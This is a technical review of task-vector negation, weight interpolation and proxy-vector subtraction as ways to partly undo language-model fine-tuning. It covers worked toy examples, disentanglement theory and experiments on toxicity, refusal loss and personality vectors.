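# Task-vector negation and weight interpolation as partial rollback of language model fine-tuning

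## What the two edits do to a model's weights

Fine-tuning trains an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually to make it better at one kind of work. It often changes other behaviour too. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024), Farn, Su and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on benign data: worked reasoning problems, doctor–patient conversations, computer code and calls to software tools. The models generally got better at the tasks, but in every setting they also complied with harmful requests more often than before.

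A developer with such a model wants to remove the new habit and keep the new skill. Retraining the earlier model on better data might work, but it requires another training run and knowing which data caused the habit. Task-vector negation and weight interpolation edit the finished model instead and take less compute. Negation subtracts from the model's weights a difference that represents the habit. Interpolation averages the model's weights with those of an earlier version.

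A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of them. Let θ₀ be the checkpoint from which fine-tuning started (the ancestor) and θ₁ the checkpoint it produced (the fine-tuned model). Both list the weights in the same order, so subtracting θ₀ from θ₁ entry by entry gives the task vector, τ = θ₁ − θ₀. Farn and colleagues used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training small low-rank matrices, whose product is added to the original weights. After a LoRA fine-tune, the task vector is that product, and taking a fraction of the update means scaling the product.

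*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) introduced the averaging edit in this form, called it WiSE-FT, and used it on image classifiers that had become less robust to unfamiliar kinds of images during fine-tuning. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) named the task vector and showed that adding and subtracting such vectors can change what a model does.

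### When subtraction and averaging are the same edit

Negation has a strength λ, the multiple of the task vector that one subtracts. Interpolation has a share α, the weight of the fine-tuned model in the average (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁. If the vector is the model's own update, the two edits coincide:

θ₁ − λτ = θ₁ − λ(θ₁ − θ₀) = λθ₀ + (1 − λ)θ₁

The right-hand side is the weighted average with α = 1 − λ. This equality holds exactly for any network.

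Suppose a model has only two weights, with values θ₀ = (1.0, 2.0) before fine-tuning and θ₁ = (1.4, 1.6) after. The task vector is θ₁ − θ₀ = (0.4, −0.4). Subtracting a quarter of it from θ₁ gives (1.4 − 0.1, 1.6 + 0.1) = (1.3, 1.7). Averaging θ₀ and θ₁ with α = 0.75 gives 0.25 × (1.0, 2.0) + 0.75 × (1.4, 1.6), which is also (1.3, 1.7).

At λ = 1 the subtraction returns the ancestor exactly, removing both the habit and all of the gains. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, define negation as this full return. They prove that, for an idealised and very wide transformer, the resulting model has with high probability a larger expected error on the fine-tuning task than the fine-tuned model. This result is unsurprising, but it means that full self-subtraction is useless for keeping a skill.

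When λ is above 1, the edit extrapolates past the ancestor. At λ = 2, the two-weight model is at (0.6, 2.4), as far from the ancestor as the fine-tuned model but on the opposite side. No training run produced that point, and we can't predict much about a model there from how the two endpoints behave. The edit can also extrapolate past the fine-tuned model, with α above 1 or a negative λ. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tried this with an instruction-tuned model, which is a pretrained text predictor trained further to follow instructions. Its accuracy on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 75.4% at α = 1.1 to 10.3% at α = 2.

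Interpolating between the endpoints shrinks every part of the update by the same fraction. Suppose that in the two-weight example the first weight carried the skill and the second the habit. With λ = 0.25, three quarters of each change would remain, and any other λ would also shrink both changes equally. So averaging can remove a habit and spare a skill only if the two behaviours respond differently to the same proportional cut, with the habit fading while most of the skill remains.

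Interpolation sometimes affects what a model learned in fine-tuning unevenly. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained image classifiers on data with many wrong labels, then moved the weights along the straight line from the pretrained model to the fine-tuned one. Accuracy on correctly labelled training examples rose first, and the model fitted the wrong labels only later on the line, so accuracy on new test images peaked partway along. Wrong labels are a favourable case because networks tend to learn simple, common patterns before they memorise exceptions. A habit that a language model learns early and easily might instead appear early on the line.

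If fine-tuning changes only a final linear layer, averaging the weights of two models is equivalent to averaging their outputs. But a deep network is not linear in its weights, and Wortsman and colleagues note that averaging all the layers of two networks typically produces a network no more accurate than an untrained one. The exceptions are networks that share part of their training history. Researchers often find that the loss stays low along the straight line between the weights of such networks, a property called linear mode connectivity. A fine-tuned model and its ancestor necessarily share training history, so they are good candidates for averaging, but that does not guarantee that every behaviour changes smoothly between them.

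### Three operations called negation

Papers use "negation" for three different calculations, and the differences matter for rollback. In the table, τₚ is a proxy vector, which is a task vector from a separate fine-tune made to display the unwanted trait.

| Operation | Formula | Does it roll back the fine-tune? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the model's own update | θ₁ − λτ | Yes, all parts of it in equal proportion |
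| Subtract a proxy vector from the fine-tuned model | θ₁ − λτₚ | In part, if the proxy matches the habit's share of the update |
| Subtract a proxy vector from the ancestor | θ₀ − λτₚ | No |

Subtracting a proxy vector from the fine-tuned model is meant to move the weights off the line between θ₀ and θ₁. In the toy example, the habit's share of the update was (0, −0.4). A developer who knew this could subtract it and reach (1.4, 2.0), which keeps the whole skill and none of the habit. No average of the two checkpoints gives this point. In a real model nobody knows the habit's share, so the developer subtracts a proxy for it instead.

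Mozafari and colleagues assume that the weight update from partly corrupted training data is the sum of a clean part and a corruption part. To estimate the corruption part, they briefly train the fine-tuned model on a small set of deliberately corrupted examples, which makes the corruption worse, and record how the weights change. They then subtract a multiple of that change from the fine-tuned model's weights. The small set need not contain any of the original training examples.

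*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026), a study of robot-control models, obtains proxy vectors by training a LoRA specialist for each skill from a shared base. It then subtracts the specialist's vector from a model that had learned many skills together. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) proposes avoiding the auxiliary fine-tune by converting steering vectors (directions that researchers add to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour) into weight changes.

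All of these are estimates. A proxy fine-tune teaches the model the topic, tone and format of the proxy data along with the trait, and the subtraction removes some of that too. The harm this does depends on weight disentanglement, the property that each task vector changes the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs.

Subtracting the vector from the ancestor does not undo any training, because the ancestor never went through the fine-tune. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on toxic internet comments, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original GPT-2 and obtained a model less toxic than the original. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives this version as the formula for negation. The edited model lies beyond the ancestor, at α = −λ on the line to the toxic model, and never existed at any stage of training.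 Such an experiment can show that a direction in weight space carries a behaviour, but it leaves open whether subtraction can remove that behaviour from a model that learned it together with something worth keeping.

### Which ancestor

"The earlier model" is ambiguous for most language models in use, because they have been trained in several stages. A model typically starts out pretrained, which means it predicts text and rarely refuses anything. Developers then train it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, and someone else may fine-tune the result for a specific task. To roll back only the last stage, θ₀ should be the instruction-tuned checkpoint. If θ₀ is the pretrained checkpoint, the task vector also includes the instruction tuning, and averaging with α = 0.75 removes a quarter of both updates.

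Farn and colleagues averaged the fine-tuned model's weights with those of its instruction-tuned ancestor, θ₀. Compliance with harmful requests often fell back to nearly the ancestor's level, and task performance held up or improved. In this case the refusal behavior comes from θ₀, so each increase in the ancestor's share of the average should strengthen it.

Hu and colleagues averaged instruction-tuned models with their pretrained ancestors for a different purpose, which was to make the models' confidence match their accuracy again. Their main experiments follow an arc between the two sets of weights, but they report similar trade-offs for a straight line. They also tested the averaged models on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output on which higher scores are safer. With 90% of the instruction-tuned model and 10% of the pretrained one, Gemma-3-12B's score dropped from 86.4 to 58.2, and Qwen-2.5-7B's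 from 82.8 to 58.1. The pretrained ancestors scored 43.2 and 60.3. Moving a tenth of the way back therefore removed about two thirds of Gemma's gain from instruction tuning on this test, and all of Qwen's. Hu and colleagues name weaker refusals as a risk but do not measure them, though the toxicity scores give good reason to worry about them.

All nine of Hu and colleagues' Qwen averages scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, slightly below the pretrained Qwen. The gaps are small and may be noise, but if real, they count against the paper's claim that an average of the two models is inherently at least as safe as the pretrained one. Each weight in an average lies between the corresponding weights of the two models, but this doesn't guarantee that the averaged model's behaviour lies between theirs.

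An early checkpoint from the fine-tuning run can also serve as the ancestor. This makes sense if the habit appeared late, since the early checkpoint then has some of the skill but not the habit. In their image experiments, Ilharco and colleagues found that the task vector settles into its final direction early in fine-tuning. Where that holds, shortening the vector afterwards resembles stopping training sooner. Mozafari and colleagues describe interpolation as a form of early stopping applied after training.

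### What the edits need

Averaging and subtracting the model's own update both require the ancestor's stored weights. The proxy method of Mozafari and colleagues does not, because its vector is the difference between two versions of the fine-tuned model. All three methods require the fine-tuned model's weights, so access through a company's online interface is not enough.

The models must have the same architecture because the arithmetic pairs each weight in one with its counterpart in the other. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) states that, for subtraction, the update being removed must be in the target model's own parameter space. In practice, matching architectures are probably not enough. Ilharco and colleagues ran all their experiments on models fine-tuned from the same pretrained starting point.

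Choosing the strength of an edit usually requires validation data, which are examples held back from training. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 for someone who knows nothing about the domain. Farn and colleagues tried nine values of α, from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the one that did best on validation data for the new task, not on safety tests. Mozafari and colleagues, when removing a backdoor (a hidden trigger that forces a chosen answer), take the smallest λ at which the trigger works on at most 1% of their proxy examples. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* looks first for the smallest λ at which the robot never completes the unwanted skill, and then for the highest success on control tasks, which the edit should leave unaffected.

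These rules can lead to very different models on the same line. Choosing λ only by how much it reduces the habit favors a large value, which can damage general abilities, according to the merging survey. The habit may remain if λ is chosen only by performance on the new task.

### What to compare the edited model with

An edit is judged by comparing the edited model with up to three others. The ancestor shows how often the habit occurred before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model shows how much skill the edit should preserve. An edited model could compare well with both and still be a poor substitute for a model that never learned the habit. The third comparison is therefore with a retrained reference, which is trained from the ancestor on the same data without the unwanted part.

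Mozafari and colleagues train such a model and call it the Oracle. They measure how much of the gap an edit closes:

recovery = (edited − fine-tuned) / (reference − fine-tuned)

Each term is accuracy on clean test data, so an edit that changes nothing scores 0 and one that matches the reference's accuracy scores 1. The formal goal is stricter because it requires the edited model's predictions to stay close to the reference's across the whole mixture of clean and corrupted inputs. Two models can have equal accuracy while making different mistakes.

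For language models, producing the retrained reference takes a lot of compute, and sometimes no such reference exists. Farn and colleagues fine-tuned on data with no harmful examples, so there is no obvious subset to leave out, and a second run on the same data would probably weaken safety again. In such cases, the best available standard uses the ancestor as the benchmark for safety and the fine-tuned model as the benchmark for the task.

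An edit may only suppress a trait, so that ordinary tests no longer show it but a little further training or an unusual prompt brings it back. If the edit has removed the trait, it should return no more easily than it would appear in the ancestor. To check this, an experimenter has to try to elicit the trait from the edited model and the ancestor in the same ways.

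## Theory of when one trait can be removed without disturbing others

Suppose that a trait has a numerical score, such as the log-odds that a model complies with a harmful request. The trait's gradient g lists how fast the score rises as each weight increases. If a developer subtracts λv from the weights and the step is small, then

change in trait ≈ −λ g·v

where the dot product g·v multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. To a first approximation, the edit leaves a trait alone when v is orthogonal to that trait's gradient, meaning that their dot product is zero.

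In an invented model with two weights, an unwanted trait has gradient g_bad = (1, 0) and a wanted trait has gradient g_keep = (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting (1, 0) from the weights lowers the unwanted trait by 1 but also lowers the wanted one by 0.6. Subtracting (0.8, −0.6), a vector of the same length, lowers the unwanted trait by 0.8 and leaves the wanted one unchanged, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. This second vector is g_bad minus its component along g_keep, rescaled to length 1.

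To preserve more traits, v would have to be orthogonal to all of their gradients. Such a direction probably exists in a model with billions of weights. Knowing what to protect is harder, because nobody can list the gradients of everything a language model should keep doing. The approximation's leading error is also proportional to λ², so an edit ten times as large has about a hundred times the error.

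### Why averaging can be selective

Because interpolation shrinks the whole update equally, it can separate two traits only if they respond to α at different points. Let K be the probability that a model shows a wanted skill and U the probability that it shows an unwanted habit, and suppose that

K = σ(12(α − 0.3)) and U = σ(12(α − 0.8))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes one half at z = 0. These curves are invented, but they show what selectivity requires.

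| Share α of the fine-tuned model | Wanted skill K | Unwanted habit U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ancestor) | 2.7% | 0.007% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.55 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 1 (fine-tuned model) | 99.98% | 92% |

At α = 0.55, the model keeps nearly all of the skill and loses most of the habit. If both curves had the same midpoint, they would be identical, and no value of α would remove the habit while keeping the skill. If the midpoints were swapped, averaging would remove the skill before the habit.

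The midpoints differ because the skill and the habit start from different log-odds. Fine-tuning adds 12 to both, raising the skill's log-odds from −3.6 to 8.4 and the habit's from −9.6 to 2.4. The skill ends much further above zero, the point where a trait becomes more likely than not, so cutting the update by 45% takes the habit back below zero but leaves the skill above it. Averaging can therefore be selective even when it lowers both log-odds equally, provided that fine-tuning left the skill with higher log-odds than the habit.

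The 5% that remains is still about 700 times the ancestor's rate. A test with a few dozen prompts might well miss it.

### Weight disentanglement

Proxy subtraction needs a stronger condition, which concerns whole outputs instead of single scores. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard introduced it in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) under the name weight disentanglement. Take several tasks, each with its own set of inputs Dᵢ and its own task vector τᵢ from a shared ancestor θ₀, and write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x. The network is disentangled if, for every choice of coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on,

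f(x; θ₀ + Σ cₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + cᵢτᵢ) when x is in Dᵢ

f(x; θ₀ + Σ cₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀) when x is in none of the sets

Suppose a fine-tune's update were exactly the sum of a skill vector and a habit vector. Under disentanglement, subtracting the habit vector from the fine-tuned model would be a perfect selective rollback. The model's outputs on the habit's inputs would return to the ancestor's, and its outputs on the skill's inputs would not change.

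Many traits of language models cannot meet this definition because they appear on the same inputs. Suppose a fine-tune teaches a model both to write better code and to flatter the programmer. A request for code then belongs to both input sets, so the definition requires the output to depend only on the skill vector and also only on the flattery vector. Setting either coefficient to zero shows that this is possible only if neither vector changes the output. The second line of the definition also fails when a narrow fine-tune has broad effects, as in emergent misalignment, where training on narrow harmful data leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts.

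Researchers measure departures from the ideal with a disentanglement error. For two tasks, this is how often a model with only the relevant task's vector and a model with both vectors predict different labels. Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard (2024), in *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*, mapped this error for image classifiers with several kinds of pretraining and found a region of low error around the pretrained weights in all of them. The region was clearest for CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and weaker for two models pretrained on images without labels. Hazimeh and colleagues conclude that disentanglement is a general consequence of pretraining.

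That conclusion is probably too strong for rollback. Low error very close to θ₀ is partly automatic, because the two models being compared are identical when the coefficients are zero. When Hazimeh and colleagues added eight task vectors together, the best common coefficient was between 0 and 0.15. The resulting models were only two or three percentage points better than models with an untouched pretrained network and a newly trained output layer, and one showed no gain. Removing a habit from a fully fine-tuned model involves coefficients near 1, where these experiments provide much weaker support for the conclusion.

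### The tangent-space account

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for disentanglement in a simplified version of the network. They applied the first-order approximation to its whole output:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

The Jacobian ∇f(x; θ₀) contains the gradient of each output at the ancestor, and τᵀ∇f is the dot product of the task vector with each of these gradients. The functions of this form make up the tangent space at θ₀. In extremely wide networks, training moves each weight so little that the linear approximation becomes accurate. The course of training then depends on the neural tangent kernel, which for two inputs is the dot product of their gradients. A large value means the two inputs rely on the same weights, so training on one also changes the output on the other.

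Ordinary fine-tuning does not stay exactly in the tangent space. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) has a section titled "Task arithmetic is not a consequence of linear fine-tuning", and presents the link between weight directions and tasks as an empirical finding about large pretrained models. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues instead made the approximation exact by fine-tuning the linearised model given by the right-hand side of the formula.

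Linearisation helps because it makes the effects of different task vectors additive. In an ordinary network, the effect of one vector depends on which others are present. In a second-order expansion of the output, this dependence appears as a cross term between each pair of vectors, which a linearised model lacks.

Each linearised model, however, learns its own task somewhat less well, presumably because it can only recombine the gradients that the ancestor already provides. *Mastering Task Arithmetic* (Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues, 2025) reports both the accuracy of merged models and that accuracy as a share of what the separate specialists achieve. For a small CLIP model with eight image tasks, dividing the first figure by the second gives an average of about 87% for linearised specialists and about 90% for ordinary ones. But the linearised version was ahead after merging, at 74.3% against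 70.4%, because it lost less to interference. On T5-small, a small language model and the only one in this comparison, the merged linearised version was slightly behind, at 73.0% against 74.2%, so better separation does not always make up for weaker specialists.

Yoshida and colleagues also prove that linearisation is not sufficient for disentanglement. On an input x_A from task A, a linearised model with both vectors adds the term τ_Bᵀ∇f(x_A; θ₀), which is the effect of B's vector on A's input. Nothing in the linearisation makes that term zero. Disentanglement requires

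τ_Aᵀ∇f(x_B; θ₀) = 0 and τ_Bᵀ∇f(x_A; θ₀) = 0

for all inputs of both tasks. This is the orthogonality condition from the two-weight example, applied to every input and output at once.

They measure the violation with an indicator called τJp, short for the product of τ and the Jacobian:

τJp = ½ (‖τ_Aᵀ∇f(x_B; θ₀)‖² + ‖τ_Bᵀ∇f(x_A; θ₀)‖²)

averaged over the data of each task. Across pairs of image tasks, a higher τJp went with a larger loss of accuracy after merging, with correlations of −0.80, −0.84 and −0.61 in three sizes of CLIP. The indicator also works as a training penalty. Adding it while fine-tuning the small CLIP model raised merged accuracy from 74.3% to 84.5%. The penalty needs example inputs from the tasks to protect but no labels for them.

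In the closest test to removing a trait from a language model, Yoshida and colleagues trained vectors on toxic comments and subtracted them from pretrained GPT-2, using the largest coefficient that barely worsened its prediction of ordinary text. The rate of toxic output fell from 1.3 to 1.1 with an ordinary vector, 0.9 with a linearised one and 0.4 with the penalty. The original rate left little room for improvement. Like the GPT-2 experiment by Ilharco and colleagues, the test changed a pretrained model rather than rolling back fine-tuning.

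A developer who receives a finished model cannot linearise its fine-tuning, but could train the proxy vector with the penalty, using inputs on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. In one case, Yoshida and colleagues applied the penalty to an existing linearised vector, and about 100 further training steps removed most of the interference between two image tasks. It is not known whether this would work for subtracting a proxy from an ordinary fine-tuned language model.

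The theory may not fit the rollback of a fine-tuned language model well. It evaluates the Jacobian at the ancestor, while a rollback starts from the fine-tuned model, whose gradients may differ. It assumes that the weights have moved only a little, which may not be true after long fine-tuning. It also treats the output as a single prediction, but a language model feeds each word it writes back in as input, so a small change early in a reply can alter everything after it. Yoshida and colleagues leave tests on larger language models to future work.

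### Separate features and orthogonal vectors

The condition on the Jacobian does not explain why a network would satisfy it. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, propose that the condition holds when different tasks use different internal features. They treat each column of a layer's weight matrix as one feature, and assign a feature to a task if the model's output on that task's inputs is sensitive to that feature. In the ideal case, which they call task-feature specialization, no feature belongs to two tasks.

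Under linearisation, specialization guarantees disentanglement. Training on task B changes only the columns that B's outputs depend on. The gradient on A's inputs is zero for all of those columns, since A does not use them. Every term in τ_Bᵀ∇f(x_A; θ₀) therefore has a zero factor, so the sum is zero.

If tasks A and B share a feature, training on B changes that feature and A's output depends on it, so the product is usually not zero and the guarantee fails. Liu and colleagues accept that this is the normal situation. It seems close to unavoidable in language models, because almost every trait relies on the features that represent grammar, topic and what the user wants.

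Liu and colleagues also prove that specialization makes the columns for different tasks orthogonal. They found that the angles between columns in a pretrained CLIP model cluster sharply around 90 degrees, and they count this as a clue that the model has specialized features. The clue is weak because two random directions in 768 dimensions, the model's width, usually lie within about four degrees of a right angle. An untrained network would therefore show much the same pattern.

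Many papers instead examine whether the task vectors themselves are orthogonal. Near-orthogonal task vectors do not guarantee separate behaviour, as another two-weight example shows. Suppose the wanted task has two inputs, with gradients (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), and training moves the weights by the sum of the two gradients. The task vector is then (0, 1.6), which is exactly orthogonal to an unwanted vector (1, 0). Yet subtracting (1, 0) lowers the score on the first input by 0.6 and raises it on the second by 0.6. The average score stays the same, so a control task scored only by its average would not show the damage. τJp detects it because it squares the effect on each input before averaging.

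Liu and colleagues add a fine-tuning penalty that pushes the columns of each weight update towards being orthogonal to one another. Their argument that this reduces interference between tasks relies on approximating the Jacobian on a task's inputs by the direction of that task's own vector. In the example above, each gradient is fairly well aligned with the task vector (cosine 0.8), but the approximation still misses a change of 0.6 on each input.

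The penalty helped in practice when Liu and colleagues subtracted task vectors from a small pretrained CLIP model. It lowered the model's remaining accuracy on the subtracted tasks from 25.1% to 18.6%, while accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, stayed at about 64%. For linearised models, the penalty made almost no difference at two of the three sizes they tried. All of these models classify images, and all of the subtractions started from the pretrained model.

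Orthogonality is not necessary for adding task vectors either. Sun and Raskutti fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on several text tasks and added pairs of the resulting vectors. Some pairs were clearly correlated, yet the combined models still did well on both tasks. Two tasks that push the weights in a similar direction may help each other, but the same overlap would be harmful when the aim is to remove one trait and keep another.

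### What the corollary on negation proves

Sun and Raskutti's corollary on full self-subtraction compares the fine-tuned model only with its ancestor, so it establishes that fine-tuning improved the model at the task it was trained on. It does not cover a second trait, a control task or any strength other than λ = 1, so it cannot support a claim that negation is selective.

A lemma in the same paper is more informative. It states that a wide enough transformer stays close to its linear approximation during fine-tuning, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. If the approximation holds along the whole line back to the ancestor, subtracting part of the update gives

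f(x; θ₁ − λτ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (1 − λ) τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

In the setting where the theory is most reliable, self-subtraction shrinks every change that fine-tuning made to the outputs by the same factor, regardless of trait. It can therefore separate two traits only through thresholds like those in the table above.

Real language models do not closely match that setting. Sun and Raskutti analyse a network trained with squared error to predict a single number. The network has no information about word positions and scales its attention scores differently from usual practice. They assume that pretraining starts from random weights, and prove that in a wide enough network the weights stay close to their starting values. Pretraining a modern language model almost certainly changes its internal features a great deal, so this may be the largest gap between the analysis and practice.

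### Linear mode connectivity

Interpolation also requires that the models between the two endpoints work at all. One can check this by measuring the loss along the straight line and comparing it with what one would get by averaging the endpoint losses in the same proportions:

barrier = the largest value, over α between 0 and 1, of L((1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁) − [(1 − α)L(θ₀) + αL(θ₁)]

Linear mode connectivity means that the barrier is close to zero. It can fail badly even for two networks that compute the same function. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute relu(x) − relu(−x), which always equals x, where relu(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. Its incoming and outgoing weights are both (1, −1). Swapping the two units changes both to (−1, 1) without changing the function. But the average of the two networks has all weights zero, so it outputs 0 for every input.

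A fine-tuned model starts from its ancestor's arrangement of units, which makes such a mismatch less likely, but a common starting point is not always enough. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested interpolation in reinforcement learning, which trains a policy (a network that chooses actions) to collect reward. Two policies learned to control a simulated running animal from the same initial weights. Policy A learned from a scripted teacher that preferred speed, and policy B from one that preferred slow, energy-efficient movement. Both teachers then scored each interpolated policy, with scores averaged over five repetitions.

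| Share of policy B | Score from teacher A | Score from teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 40% | 1,029 | 636 |
| 50% | 820 | 498 |
| 60% | 896 | 546 |
| 80% | 2,428 | 1,548 |

Near the middle, both scores fell to about a third of their level at a 20% or 80% share, so the mixed policy was worse at the task, not a compromise between the two teachers. The table leaves out the two original policies, so the total loss from interpolation may be larger than it shows.

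Adikari and colleagues suggest that the two policies were not in a linearly connected region, though they did not measure a barrier. Their setup also differs from rollback because neither policy was trained from the other. Both began from untrained weights and learned everything separately. A fine-tuned language model starts from weights that already work and usually moves a much shorter distance, so averaging it with those starting weights should be safer. The experiment is still a reason for caution about long training stages that move the weights far, and about averaging two different fine-tunes of the same model.

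Connectivity is also weaker than what a rollback needs. It rules out a barrier in the loss along the line, but the loss on the new task still has to rise somewhere on the way back to an ancestor that cannot do that task. Connectivity applies only to a particular loss on a particular dataset. A low barrier on coding problems does not show how often the same models refuse harmful requests, so a developer has to measure refusal rates separately at each α.

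### The feature-overlap model

Connectivity explains why an average might work, but not why it might be better than either endpoint at something. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) offers a theoretical explanation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people prefer, but often weakens some of its other abilities. The paper averages the final model with its ancestor, the instruction-tuned checkpoint from just before RLHF, and aims to explain why this gave an unusually good balance between preferred answers and other abilities.

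Their model is a simple classifier. Each of two networks relies on n features of the input, and n_o of those features are common to both. Every feature is unreliable and fails with probability p. The averaged network averages both the choice of features and the weights on them. Lin and colleagues then compare two extreme cases, one in which the two tasks have the same possible answers and one in which they have no answers in common. The benefit of averaging is greater in the case with the same answers, by

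F_p(√2 (1 − p)n / √(n + n_o)) − F_p((1 − p)√n)

where F_p is a cumulative distribution function, so it never falls as the number inside it rises.

For example, if n = 20 and p = 0.5, the second bracket contains 2.24. The first contains 3.16 if the networks share no features, 2.58 if they share half, and 2.24 if they share all of them, which makes the difference zero. When two networks answer the same kind of question from different evidence, averaging pools the evidence, and unreliable features are less likely to fail all at once. When the tasks are unrelated, one network's features don't help predict the other's answers, so averaging improves neither.

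Lin and colleagues extend this from a one-layer classifier to deep networks such as transformers by informal analogy. Layers near the input represent basic properties such as word meanings, which most tasks need, so averaging those layers should help most. Their experiments with a small language model fit this prediction. The theoretical model assumes that features fail independently and that the average gives both networks equal weight. But in a language model, the ancestor and the fine-tuned model often give different answers for the same next word, so moving towards one answer means moving away from the other.

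This is compatible with the account by Liu and colleagues, in which tasks should have as little in common as possible, because the two accounts concern different goals. Subtracting a habit is safest when the habit and the skill use separate features. Averaging is most useful when the ancestor and the fine-tuned model can both do the task but rely on partly different features to do it. The threshold example fits this account of averaging, since the skill has an earlier midpoint when the ancestor starts closer to having it, and more of the skill then survives at low α.

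The feature-overlap model predicts that averaging will also strengthen the unwanted habit if the ancestor already has some tendency towards it and the fine-tuned model has the same tendency through different features.

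## Experiments that subtract a behaviour or skill

In most experiments on subtracting a behaviour, researchers fine-tune a model to display the behaviour, subtract the resulting vector at one or more strengths, and measure both the behaviour (the target) and a set of control tasks.

Almost any large enough change to a network's weights will impair its abilities, so a lower score on the target behaviour or skill is weak evidence that the edit removed it specifically. Careful experiments therefore repeat the edit with a random vector of the same size. If the random vector lowers the target score just as much, the direction of the task vector made no difference. If it harms performance on the control tasks just as much, that harm probably comes from the size of the edit.

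### Toxicity and image recognition

Ilharco and colleagues made their toxic vector by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on online comments with toxicity ratings above 0.8 out of 1. An automatic classifier judged the toxicity of 1,000 passages from each model. The control was perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In a parallel experiment with CLIP ViT-L/14, the targets were eight recognition tasks, such as reading house numbers and identifying car models, and the control was ImageNet. The CLIP target figures below are averages over the eight tasks.

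| Model | GPT-2: toxic passages | GPT-2: perplexity | CLIP: target accuracy | CLIP: ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained ancestor | 4.8% | 16.4 | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Fine-tuned on the target | 57% | 16.6 | 94.0% | 72.6% |
| Ancestor minus task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Ancestor with random vector | 4.8% | 16.4 | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | above 10 billion | 3.9% | 16.3% |

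Gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the target examples, eliminated toxic passages only by destroying GPT-2's ability to write. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on non-toxic comments did less damage, but it left 1.8% of passages toxic and raised perplexity to 17.2, so negation did better on both measures.

The random vector changed neither toxicity nor perplexity in GPT-2, so the direction of the toxic vector must account for both the drop in toxicity and the small rise in perplexity. In CLIP, the random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points, as much as negation did. That loss seems to come from moving the weights that far in any direction, whereas most of the 45.8-point loss on the target tasks is specific to the task vectors. Negation did not erase those tasks completely, since the edited models scored 19% and guessing would score about 5% on average.

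Both edits started from the pretrained model, so they moved past it and did not test a return to it. A successful rollback of toxic fine-tuning would end near 4.8% toxic passages, well above the 0.8% here. Perplexity on encyclopaedia articles is also a narrow control. For example, it would probably not detect that a model had become evasive about some groups of people.

### Personality, reasoning and bias in newer models

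In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. They fine-tuned ten copies, each on 10,000 dialogues showing a high or low level of one of the "Big Five" personality traits. They then subtracted each copy's task vector from the original model at λ = 1. The edited models gave free-text answers to a personality questionnaire, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for the relevant trait.

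| Trait | Unedited model | High-trait vector subtracted | Low-trait vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Subtracting a low-trait vector lowered the score for all five traits, though it should have raised the score if the vectors represented only personality. Sun and colleagues write that it increased the score, but this is true only relative to the models produced by subtracting the high-trait vector.

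On average, subtracting a high-trait vector lowered the score by 1.44 points, and subtracting a low-trait vector lowered it by 0.55. Subtracting either kind of vector may lower the score by about 1.0, with the trait making the drop about 0.45 larger for high-trait vectors and about 0.45 smaller for low-trait ones. If so, more than half of the apparent effect of subtracting a vector such as "high extraversion" is unrelated to the trait.

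The result may reflect the edited models' disclaimers about being an AI without feelings, which a rater would probably score low on almost any trait. All ten vectors came from dialogue data and had cosine similarities above 0.3 with one another, so subtracting any of them also removed some ability to converse. Sun and colleagues give the same explanation. They found that instruction-following held up at up to twice the normal strength, but they tested this on models with a vector added, so they did not measure the size of subtraction's side effects.

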